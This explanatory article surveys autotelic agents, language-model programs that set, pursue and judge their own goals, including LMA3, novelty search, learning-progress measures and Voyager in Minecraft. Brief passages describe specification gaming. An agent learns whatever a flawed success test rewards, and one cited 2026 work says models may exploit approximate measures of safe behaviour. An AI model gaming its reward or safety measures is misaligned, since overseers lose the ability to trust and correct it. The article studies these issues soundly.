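# Language-model agents that set and pursue their own goals

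## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

An autotelic agent is a computer program that generates its own goals, pursues them and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Most AI agents instead try to complete tasks that people give them. Since 2023 researchers have built autotelic agents around large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models can put new goals into plain words, which earlier agents could do only in very limited ways. Researchers mainly study how much ability an agent gains by choosing its own goals and how much control its designer gives up, where control means being able to predict, steer and stop what the agent pursues.

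### Where the idea comes from

In 1975 the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the concept of flow, the absorbed state of a person whose skill roughly matches the difficulty of what they are doing. He used "autotelic" for activities that people take up for their own sake. The AI researcher Luc Steels turned this into a rule for machines. Experimenters had been deciding when simulated agents that develop a language should move from words to simple constructions and then to complex ones. Steels (2003) had the agents track their own performance and keep challenge and skill in balance, and their language grew more complex without experimenters deciding when each step should happen. Steels (2004), *The Autotelic Principle*, is a chapter about this rule. "Autotelic" had a narrower meaning then than it does now, since these agents adjusted how hard their task was but did not invent the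 task.

Another contribution came from developmental robotics, which models machine learning on the way children develop. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (Oudeyer, 2004) described a drive that pushes a robot towards situations in which it learns fastest. The robot began with what was easy to learn, moved on to harder things and avoided situations where it could learn nothing. The drive made the robot prefer some experiences to others, but the robot still had no goals.

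The current meaning of "autotelic" comes from a 2020 survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, published in a journal in 2022. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.) The survey distinguishes two kinds of inner drive. A drive for knowledge rewards an agent for encountering surprises or predicting better, while a drive for competence rewards it for reaching goals it has set itself. The survey uses "autotelic" only for agents with a drive for competence of this kind.

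### A description and a success test

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates or a sentence, and $R_g$ is a success test, a function that measures whether the agent achieved it. For a robot arm that has to move a block, the description might be a target position, and the test might return 1 if the block lies within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise. A success test is harder to write for a goal like "tidy the kitchen", even though the goal is easy to describe.

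A goal's description and its test both matter, because the agent learns from the test, not the wording. If the description is "wash the plate" but the test only checks that the plate is in the sink, the agent will learn to put plates in sinks.

An instruction-following agent also has goals in this sense. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard setup. The agent receives a goal $g$ in words. At each step it chooses an action based on the goal and everything it has seen and done so far. At the end, a reward function $R(\tau, g)$ returns 1 if the whole run $\tau$ completed the task and 0 if it did not. To make this agent autotelic, $g$ and $R$ must come from the agent instead of a person, but the way it acts does not have to change.

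An agent can take over some parts of goal-setting without taking over all of them. The survey counts an agent as autotelic as soon as it selects its own goals, even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals and all the tests for success. More advanced agents also learn how to describe goals, which goals are valid and how to score them. The survey even interprets Agent57, a game-playing program, as autotelic. At the start of each episode, Agent57 picks how heavily to weigh the game's score against an internal reward for exploring. The program chooses its own goal only if the mechanism that picks this weighting counts as part of the agent. Because the label depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, it is of little use for judging autonomy, and it is more useful to ask which parts of goal-setting each system does itself.

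An agent told to improve a program may decide for itself what to try next, but these subgoals serve a goal someone else set. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) say that well-known research systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve choose their own approaches to a fixed problem that people supply.

Some agents take goals from people and also set their own. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that proposes a task if the user gives none, and that may refine or replace a task the user does give. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) had earlier argued for this middle ground in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. Their model is guided play, in which an adult neither dictates each step to a child nor leaves the child alone. They write that an agent that decided everything without regard to people would be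 useless and perhaps dangerous.

### Once round the loop

An agent in a simulated kitchen described in text might already know how to pick up a plate, put it in the sink and turn on the tap.

The goal generator proposes what the agent could try next: "do the dishes", "put the plate in the sink" or "cook an omelette". The agent can already put the plate in the sink, and there are no eggs, so the selector picks "do the dishes". The actor carries the plate to the sink and turns on the tap, but runs out of time before washing anything. The success test then marks the run as a failure.

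The agent can still learn from this failed run because it has a relabeller, which reviews the run and describes what the agent did achieve: "fill the sink with the plate in it". The agent stores that description with the actions that led there. On the next round, the goal generator has a longer list to build on, and washing the plate is now one step away from something the agent can do.

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that sets its own goals in a text game called CookingWorld. Its prompt includes the example "do the dishes". Each episode lasts 25 steps. ChatGPT reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then proposes a new goal and two to four old ones that lead up to it. After the episode, ChatGPT lists up to ten things the agent achieved. A separate call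 checks that list and the goals the agent was pursuing, and the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that has produced each achievement. For the first 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT doesn't propose goals. The agent instead practises goals taken from the lists of achievements, so that later goals can build on simple ones. After 10,000 episodes, LMA3 had collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. That number overstates the variety of goals, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two.

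### What a language model takes over

The loop has five jobs in it, and a language model can do any of them.

| Job | Before language models | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generator | A fixed list or range; a network that imitates situations already seen | Writes a new goal after reading past runs |
| Selector | A random draw, or a preference for goals of middling difficulty or fast progress | Picks among candidates, or proposes only one |
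| Actor | A neural network that learns by trial and error | Writes commands or code |
| Judge | A distance threshold, a text match or a purpose-built classifier | Reads the record of the run and gives a verdict |
| Relabeller | A rule, or a simulated partner that names achievements | Lists what the run achieved |

*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the middle column. Its agent also acts in a simulated kitchen, with about 800 valid actions at each step. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called sodium chloride", and the test checks whether that phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. In the basic version, the selector draws at random from the goals met so far, and a simulated partner, implemented as a fixed list of relevant phrases, does the relabelling. The test takes little compute and makes no matching errors, but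 it also accepts "the agent" as a goal, which is always true. The scheme can still set demanding goals, because a phrase for something that doesn't exist yet, such as steam, requires the agent to work out how to make it.

The main weakness of the older methods was the goal generator. According to the survey, generators that learned from past situations could only produce goals within the range of what the agent had already encountered. In 2020, an agent called IMAGINE went beyond that range by recombining the words of known goals, but in a kitchen this method yields nonsensical goals like "open the parsley". A language model's training text includes enough about kitchens for it to avoid such goals. It can suggest "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" without anyone having defined tidiness.

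Colas and colleagues compared the verdicts of LMA3's judge, a language model, with human labels on 100 runs. The model passed 9% of the real failures and failed 9% of the real successes. When it wrongly passes a run, the agent stores a skill it does not have. The same model also wrote many of the descriptions it was checking, so the check is less independent than it should be.

Systems differ in which roles they give the language model. LMA3 uses the model as generator, relabeller and judge, but the actor only replays stored actions and adds some random ones at the end. In Nachkov and colleagues' system, by contrast, the model proposes the task, carries it out and writes a summary, and no separate judge checks the result.

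### Learning in weights and learning in writing

An agent can store what it learns in a network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, or in a separate record. In the agent of Teodorescu and colleagues, training on stored runs adjusts the weights. LMA3 trains no network. It uses ChatGPT, whose weights stay the same throughout, and stores everything it has learned in a dictionary that matches goal descriptions to action sequences. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores programs in the same way, and the agent of Nachkov and colleagues keeps notes in a file.

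Learning by writing notes to a file takes little compute and works with a frozen model, one whose weights don't change. A designer can also read the file and delete a single lesson, which nobody can do when the lesson is spread across a network's weights. But this kind of learning depends on the agent writing down the right things. Nachkov and colleagues watched their agent finish a task, fail to record that it had done so, and propose the same task on the next run. Sometimes it recorded the result but not the task, and again proposed the same task. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied for one run, then lost the advice because it had not saved it. The model was small (Qwen3-4B), so a stronger one may well keep better notes, but it would still depend on them.

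Researchers disagree about whether an agent is learning when it saves notes but its underlying model stays frozen. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that a frozen model is a fixed function from context to next word, and that notes change its input but not the function itself. On this view, Voyager's skills and the written reflections of Reflexion, a similar system, are memory rather than adaptation. Neither system has a component that predicts how the world will respond and is scored on its predictions, so neither can choose an action because of what it would learn.

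The paper mostly accepts the objection that a model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations, but it argues that the improvement disappears once the text leaves the context and doesn't steer what the agent tries next. The first point is weak for agents that keep notes in a file, since they can reload them at any time. The second seems right about the systems in question, but it isn't an argument for storing what an agent learns in weights rather than text, and the paper doesn't treat it as one. WorldLLM, one of the paper's own positive examples, keeps hypotheses about its world as plain sentences, revises them as evidence comes in, and uses them to pick actions, all with frozen weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights only between episodes, too late to help an agent revise its view during a run.

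Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test that is useful whichever side one takes. The experimenter first clears the agent's context but keeps its stored files, then clears both. If what the agent learned survives the first step but not the second, the learning was in the files.

### What the designer still fixes

Nachkov and colleagues say that no system is completely open-ended, because the implementation or the system prompt always constrains the goals. In the agents described so far, the designer decides four things before the agent proposes anything.

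- The world. LMA3's kitchen holds seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The complex goals that its generator composed were all recipes of some kind, and Colas and colleagues blame the narrowness of the kitchen.
- The prompt. LMA3's relabeller has instructions to list the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" achievements, with worked examples. When the researchers swapped 11 simple examples for 11 more abstract ones, the agent went on to find markedly more diverse goals. An agent without a language model has no prompt, but the format in which engineers let it express goals does the same work.
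- The scoring rule. A model may give the verdict, but somebody wrote its instructions. The examples for LMA3's judge lay down, for instance, that "several" ingredients means at least two.
- The permitted actions. CookingWorld has 143 actions, of which 30 to 50 are open to the agent at any moment. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues can run code and can read, write and list files.

The LMA3 paper describes its agent as learning "completely autonomously", without predefined goals or reward functions. This is a fair description of the code but not of the prompts, whose hand-written examples feature sliced peppers, roasted onions and kitchen drawers in a game very similar to the one the agent plays.

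A designer can fix these four things and still not know what the agent will pursue. LMA3's goals included "waste food", which nobody had put on a list. The language model also brings habits that the designer did not write but took on by choosing that model. When run without a user, Nachkov and colleagues' agent set itself to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers. The researchers note that these are all common exercises in the text that such models learn from.

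## Why an agent with limited foresight might choose its own goals

A planning agent works backwards from a fixed goal. To serve food on a clean plate, it has to wash a plate; to wash a plate, it has to fill the sink; and to fill the sink, it has to turn on the tap, which it can already do. This works when the agent knows which skills lead to which results. When it doesn't, designers often give it a score for how close it has come to the goal and let it try to raise that score. The main theoretical argument for self-set goals is that such a score can lead an agent away from the skills it needs.

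### How aiming at a goal can mislead

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made this argument about evolutionary algorithms, which make small random changes to candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they call a problem deceptive if following the score leads to a dead end. For example, simulated two-legged robots learning to walk might be scored by the distance they cover. The early robots all fall over, so the score favours those that fall furthest, even though falling further does not lead to walking. Balancing on the spot might lead to walking, but it earns no points.

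Balancing would be a stepping stone here, a skill that makes another skill reachable later. Lehman and Stanley claim that stepping stones often look nothing like the goal, and that the mismatch grows as the goal becomes more ambitious. If they are right, the score is least useful for the most ambitious goals.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) finds the same pattern in the history of technology. The inventors of the first engine were not thinking of aeroplanes. Engineers used the magnetron, a tube that produces microwaves, for radar, and it led to the microwave oven only after Percy Spencer noticed in 1946 that one had melted the chocolate in his pocket. These examples are weak evidence, because they leave out everything that people invented on purpose. They also support setting one's own goals more than having none, since the engineers who used magnetrons for radar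 were pursuing a goal of their own. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) extends the argument to AI safety, where any measure of safe behaviour is an approximation that a model may learn to exploit.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, ran a cleaner test by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze in a fixed time. In one condition, the algorithm scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal. In another, called novelty search, it scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished, regardless of the goal. As a control, they also used random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

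| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the closeness score needed about 56,000. The closeness score did no better than chance in the hard maze, where a robot must first move well away from the goal to get around dead ends near it.

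Novelty search lost its advantage when the maze was missing two outer walls. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about the maze. Novelty search had depended on the walls making new places hard to reach. Lehman and Stanley also chose mazes they knew to be deceptive, so their results show that a sensible-looking score can fail badly, but not how often.

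Their other main example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among variants and building on each other's work. Visitors found pictures of cars, butterflies and faces, mostly through earlier pictures that looked like something else. Those who set out to breed a particular kind of image were often frustrated. When researchers later set finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not reliably recreate them. This task was harder than the visitors', though, because the algorithm had to reproduce one particular picture, while the visitors only had to come across something they liked.

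Critics doubt that novelty search differs from ordinary goal-seeking as much as it seems to. According to *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), novelty search applied to path planning is essentially a variant of RRT, a standard planning method that spreads branches through open space until one reaches the goal. Lehman and Stanley's task was harder than finding a path, since each network had to steer, but they too used the goal to decide when a run had succeeded. Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, notes that novelty search can spend most of its effort on unpromising regions when the number of possible behaviors is very large. Restoring the goal's score as one influence among several helped the search find useful stepping stones.

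Novelty search doesn't set goals, whereas an autotelic agent turns a possible stepping stone into a goal with a success test, so that it can practise reaching it until it succeeds reliably. The maze experiments support the idea that one distant goal shouldn't determine every step, but they don't test whether practising self-set goals is a good alternative.

### The planner's reply

A defender of planning can answer that these failures come from a poor model of the world. An agent with a good enough model would work out when exploring is worthwhile, and curiosity would be one of the ways it pursued the goal it already had.

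Suppose a delivery robot can take a long road, worth 6 points, or a shortcut over a bridge, worth 10 points if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed. The robot thinks the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Without more information, it should take the long road, because the shortcut is worth only 5 points on average. If it checks the bridge first, it will get 10 points half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. So even without a separate drive to explore, the robot has a reason to check the bridge whenever checking takes away fewer than 2 points.

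The reply is right in principle, but the robot could make this calculation only because it already knew what it might find out and what each answer would be worth. An agent that doesn't know what boiling water makes possible can't put a value on learning to boil water. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem for a student dividing time between subjects. The best division depends heavily on how quickly the student will improve at each subject, which the student can't know in advance. They add that theories of optimal exploration usually require too much computation to use outside simplified laboratory tasks.

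An agent that chooses its own goals is substituting them for foresight, so it has less reason to choose them as its foresight improves. A language model whose training text includes thousands of recipes can list the steps to an omelette without experimenting. Its training helps it less in a world that the text doesn't describe.

There is also some evidence that exploring can help an agent even when it doesn't yet know how it will use what it learns. Rats that explore without reward learn things that help them with later tasks, an effect that psychologists call latent learning and associate with Edward Tolman. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) claims to provide the first explicit evidence of latent learning in language models.

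### Measuring learning progress

An agent that can't calculate what a skill will be worth can still keep track of where it is improving. Absolute learning progress on a goal $g$ is the absolute difference between its recent and earlier success rates:

$$LP(g) = |p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The selector can then choose each goal with a probability proportional to its learning progress. Suppose an agent in a kitchen has four goals.

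| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Absolute progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate in the sink | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Wash a plate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Cook a three-course meal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% |
| Slice an onion | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 42% |

The progress values add up to 0.36, so washing a plate gets 0.20/0.36, or about 56%, of the practice. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The agent spends little time putting a plate in the sink, which it can already do, and none on the meal, which is far beyond its current ability.

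The onion gets a large share because the agent has become worse at slicing it. If only improvements counted, the agent would ignore the onion and spend about 95% of its time washing plates. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that an agent should practise a task more when its performance drops, because the drop may mean that it is forgetting a skill or that the task has changed. People seem to react this way. In one experiment cited in the paper, people tried exploratory responses about 5% of the time while a task was stable and 40% of the time shortly after it changed, then gradually returned to 5%.

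Researchers measure learning progress in several ways, and Chartouny and colleagues say that no formula is standard. Some track the agent's prediction errors instead of its success at goals. Whichever measure they use, designers have to keep proportional sampling from leaving some goals unpractised, because an agent that never practises the three-course meal will never find out that it has become able to cook it. Reserving 20% of all attempts for goals drawn at random gives each of the four goals at least 5%.

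Another approach is to choose goals of medium difficulty. In Pappalardo (2026), *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, an agent practises goals whose estimated difficulty falls between two limits. The estimate leaves out the agent's first few episodes on a goal, so a goal doesn't count as too hard just because the agent needs time to adapt. But a medium success rate doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn, since an agent that guesses coin tosses will be right about half the time however long it practises.

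### The noisy television

Coin tosses are a simple case of what researchers call the noisy-television problem. Some curious agents receive a reward for surprise, measured by how badly they predict what they will see next. If such an agent finds a television showing random static, it may keep watching indefinitely, because it can't learn to predict the next picture and so its errors stay large.

Amayuelas and colleagues trace the remedy to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. One of his early designs rewarded prediction errors, while another rewarded the rate at which those errors fell. An agent rewarded for reducing its errors gets no lasting reward from static, because its errors do not shrink. Similarly, an agent that guesses coin tosses makes no true learning progress, because its true success rate stays at 0.50.

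In practice, an agent has to estimate its success rates from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it compares its last ten guesses about a coin with the ten before. Luck alone makes the two success rates differ by about 0.18 on average, almost as much as the real improvement of 0.20 in washing plates. Taking absolute values makes this worse, because random increases and decreases no longer cancel out over time. With 100 guesses in each group, the average difference drops to about 0.06, but the agent then needs 200 attempts at every goal and takes longer to notice real changes.

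Learning progress has also been difficult to estimate for agents with language models. WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its world, did best when rewarded for prediction error. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, a version rewarded for learning progress did worse because of problems estimating that progress.

Estimating progress is even harder when an agent has many goals. LMA3 collected roughly 9,000 goals in its cooking game. Attempting each one separately just 20 times would take 180,000 episodes, but its whole run lasted 10,000. An agent with this many goals has to estimate progress on one goal from its results on similar ones, as a system called MAGELLAN does.

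Better estimates would not stop an agent from pursuing goals that are learnable but pointless. An agent could learn to put a plate 10 centimetres from the edge of the table, then 11, then 12. If each distance needs some practice, the agent makes real learning progress each time, and it could continue forever without learning to cook. The robots that wandered outside the maze had a similar problem, since they kept reaching new but useless places.

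Avoiding this requires some judgement about which new skills are worth having. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) had people supply that judgement. Novelty search produced candidate robots for Lehman and Stanley's deceptive mazes, and people picked the ones that looked promising. This was three to four times faster than novelty search alone. But people can't review every goal in a long training run, so OMNI, a method from 2023, asks a language model to judge what is interesting instead.

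### How people choose what to learn

Ten and colleagues tested whether people follow learning progress by having 382 people play a guessing game. Players chose among four families of cartoon monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster liked and saw at once whether they were right. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. The fourth family's preferences were random, so, like the picture on a noisy television, they couldn't be learned. After some practice with each family, players made 250 choices of their own. Half the players were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test, and the others could play as they liked.

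The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted which family each player would choose next. For more than 70% of players in both groups, the best formula combined their recent success rate with their learning progress. Some players responded mainly to progress, while others mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who followed errors. Those who followed progress also spent less time on the random family. Since the researchers sorted players by how they had behaved, the comparison can't show that following progress caused the better results.

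Players preparing for the test chose the random family 37% of the time, more often than any other. They still learned slightly more overall, with final scores of about 79% correct against 76% for the other players. Being given a goal therefore helped on average, even though it led some people to waste effort on something they could not learn.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found that people stayed longer with an activity when they were making more progress, and that novelty and expected progress both influenced what they tried next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found similar preferences in 102 four-year-olds.

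Success rates miss some kinds of progress. Someone trying every code on a combination lock fails every time until the last, so their success rate stays at zero, yet each failure rules out a code. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this latent learning progress, meaning progress that a person can infer from knowledge of the task before their results improve. They tested it with 175 students who chose which of six potions to learn to make from a few ingredients. For each unsolved potion, the researchers calculated how much of the search remained:

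$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}}$$

A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences. After six different sequences have failed, $L$ has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the success rate is still zero. Once the player finds the recipe, $L$ becomes 0.

The model that best matched the students' choices combined $L$ with their success rate. It accounted for an estimated 63% of the students, and a version that also included how the potions were related accounted for another 22%. Ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%. On average, students favoured potions they were close to solving.

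The task suited latent progress well because each potion had one fixed recipe and every wrong attempt ruled out exactly one possibility. A goal like learning to write well has no fixed list of possibilities to eliminate. The students also chose from a fixed set of goals, so the experiment shows how people select goals but not how they invent them.

Even so, the result narrows the gap between planning and curiosity. To know how many recipes remain, a student needs the model of the task that the defender of planning asked for, but doesn't need to know what the potion will be useful for. An agent might likewise use its knowledge to estimate how fast it will learn, without deciding what the learning is for.

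### Whether sampling ideas counts as curiosity

A language model can propose dozens of different experiments in a minute. It chooses each word at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more common. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that this variety is not curiosity, because a higher temperature makes a model's proposals more varied whether or not they would teach it anything.

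They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes during the run.
- It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
- It keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context.

An open-ended curious agent must also choose for itself what to investigate.

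Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples might generate many hypotheses and test them in no particular order. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses.

Designers call several methods curious even though the methods measure only the model's own output. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method from 2025, gives a bonus for responses to which the model assigns a low probability. This bonus can encourage useful variety, but it doesn't depend on how the environment responds. Even novelty search takes results into account, since it compares where the robots ended up. If a language model describes one plan in ten different ways, the plan still leads to only one result.

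The argument is convincing about sampling, but less convincing when applied to all current agents. A coding agent that suspects two possible causes of a bug may print a variable's value to find out which is right, which looks like choosing an action for what it will reveal. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that using tools is not enough, and cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information but failed to act on it. That study shows only that agents sometimes fail in this way.

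When the relevant computation might happen inside the language model, the paper concludes only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. It suggests a test in which an experimenter offers the agent several actions that are equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the most informative one. The experimenter then switches off the signal that is supposed to drive curiosity and checks whether the preference disappears. The test is practical when engineers have built that signal as a separate part, but if the preference comes from the language model's training, there may be no separate signal to switch off. The paper bases its verdicts on the published designs of the systems it discusses, not on results from this test.

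Some systems choose actions based on what they expect to learn. AutoDiscovery, which looks for patterns in datasets, asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis, both before and after the hypothesis is tested on real data. A large change in belief earns a reward, which guides the search towards further hypotheses. AutoDiscovery chooses its own questions, but people supply the datasets.

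The four conditions fit some autotelic agents poorly. An agent that selects goals by its learning progress bases its choices on what it is likely to learn, but it may only record its successes and not predict anything about its environment. It would fail the first condition but might still choose its goals well. The criticism applies more directly to LMA3, whose goal generator proposes goals without estimating how much the agent would learn from them.

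## Minecraft agents that build a library of skills

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, weapons and buildings. It has no storyline, so players decide for themselves what to do, but they have to do some things before others. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone one and mining diamonds requires an iron one. Players call this ordering the tech tree, and researchers can easily count how many of its steps an agent has reached.

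In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from early 2023, to play Minecraft. Their agent, Voyager, proposes its own tasks, writes programs to carry them out and stores the programs that work. GPT-4's weights never change. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so Voyager's scores are out of date, but many later agents use parts of its design.

### How Voyager picks a task

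Voyager uses GPT-4 to generate its goals. It prompts GPT-4 to propose the next task for a player who wants to "discover as many diverse things as possible". The prompt describes what the player is carrying and wearing, which blocks and creatures are within 32 blocks, the landscape, the time of day, and the player's health, hunger and position. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and those it has failed. GPT-4 reasons about this information and writes one short task, such as "Mine 3 wood logs".

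Wang and colleagues withhold some of this information at first so that the agent starts with basic skills. The prompt lists nearby creatures only after the agent has completed five tasks, and health, hunger and time only after fifteen. From then on, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, also generates and answers questions about the game, such as which ores a player can find in a jungle.

Wang and colleagues compare this curriculum to Lehman and Stanley's novelty search algorithm, which measured how far each robot finished from the others. Voyager instead relies on GPT-4's judgement, giving it the list of completed tasks and an instruction to propose something novel and interesting.

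The prompt also forbids GPT-4 from proposing tasks that involve building, placing, planting or trading, because Voyager can't see the screen and so has trouble checking whether such tasks succeeded.

### From a proposal to a stored skill

The paper shows parts of Voyager's work on a stone shovel. Suppose GPT-4 has just proposed "Craft 1 stone shovel".

In response to a second prompt, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program to do this. The prompt includes functions that the researchers wrote, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`, and the five stored programs that seem most relevant. The first attempt fails, and the game returns a message that the player needs two more sticks, and two more planks to make sticks. GPT-4 uses the message to rewrite the program so that it first checks for stone, sticks and planks and collects whatever is missing.

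GPT-4 receives programming errors in the same way. In another attempt, it tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. After the error message, it made a wooden axe instead.

Another call to GPT-4 acts as the critic. It reads the task and the player's final state, and checks the inventory for a stone shovel to decide whether the task succeeded. If there is no shovel, the critic writes advice on what to do differently, and GPT-4 tries again. After four failed rounds, Voyager adds the task to its list of failures and gets a new task, though it may return to the shovel later.

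If the critic approves, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Voyager stores the program under that embedding. For a new task, Voyager makes an embedding from a rough plan for the task and the latest feedback from the game, then retrieves the five programs with the closest embeddings. In a test on 309 samples, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time.

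New programs can call old ones. The stored program for making planks, for example, calls another program that mines a log. The agent can therefore build up to harder tasks without starting from nothing each time.

A program that succeeds once may still fail in other conditions. If the inventory contains no log, the plank program mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so it can't determine which type of planks to make and the crafting step fails. It works only if the player already has a log, which was presumably the case when the critic approved it. The critic also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the player had killed a spider.

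### How Voyager compared with other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds written reflections on what went wrong, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into subgoals. All three were designed for text tasks, so the researchers adapted them to Minecraft and told each one to explore the world and get as many items as possible.

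Each method had three runs of up to 160 prompting iterations (rounds of writing and running code). The table shows how many different items each run collected and the average number of iterations needed to make the first tool of each type.

| Agent | Items per run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
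| AutoGPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without library | – | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager collected about 63 items on average. This was 3.3 times as many as earlier methods in the preprint, and 3.1 times as many in the journal version, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far and reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster.

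The figure of 15.3 is for wooden tools, the easiest milestone. The advantage shrinks to 8.5 times for stone tools and 6.4 times for iron. These ratios are also imprecise, because AutoGPT's results varied widely between runs. The milestone results show that all three AutoGPT runs made iron tools, but the item list from one run contains no tools at all, so the two sets of results conflict unless they come from different runs. Voyager still has a clear lead in exploration, because its worst run collected more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best.

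The researchers then moved the agents to a new world with nothing in their inventories. The four tasks were to make a diamond pickaxe, make a golden sword, make a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 iterations per attempt.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts | Average iterations, by task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct or Reflexion | 0 | – |
| AutoGPT | 0 | – |
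| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 to 39 |
| Voyager without library | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| Voyager | 12 | 18 to 21 |

The stored programs helped even an agent that had not written them. But Voyager solved nearly all the tasks without its library, so the library mainly made it faster. People chose these tasks and GPT-4 divided them into steps, so this test measures the value of stored skills rather than of choosing goals.

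### How much came from choosing goals

Wang and colleagues tested what each part of Voyager contributed by removing or replacing one part at a time and counting the items again.

| Change | Effect on the number of items |
|---|---|
| A random item as the next task | Fell by 93% |
| A hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond | Fell; no percentage given |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | Fell by about 82% |
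| No critic | Fell by 73% |
| No skill library | Levelled off in the later stages |
| No messages from the game, or no programming errors | Fell; no percentages given |

The fall of 93% shows that an agent like Voyager needs tasks in a sensible order, but not that the agent has to choose the order itself. A fall that large would leave Voyager with about four items, roughly as many as ReAct. The random version drew each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, so an agent with no items might have had to make a diamond sword first.

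The comparison with the hand-written list doesn't settle this either. The list's ten tasks all lead to a diamond, starting with wood and moving on to a pickaxe, stone and iron. An agent that follows the list will obtain around a dozen items, plus whatever it picks up on the way, so counting different items is an unfair way to compare it with an agent told to find as many things as possible.

Wang and colleagues did not run two better controls. One would use a list of the same 101 items, sorted by a person so that each item comes after the things it requires. The other would record the tasks from one Voyager run and assign them in the same order in a new world. If an agent given either list did as well as Voyager, most of the benefit would come from the order. If Voyager still did better, the benefit would probably come from adapting to its surroundings, for instance by collecting sand and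 cactus when it starts in a desert.

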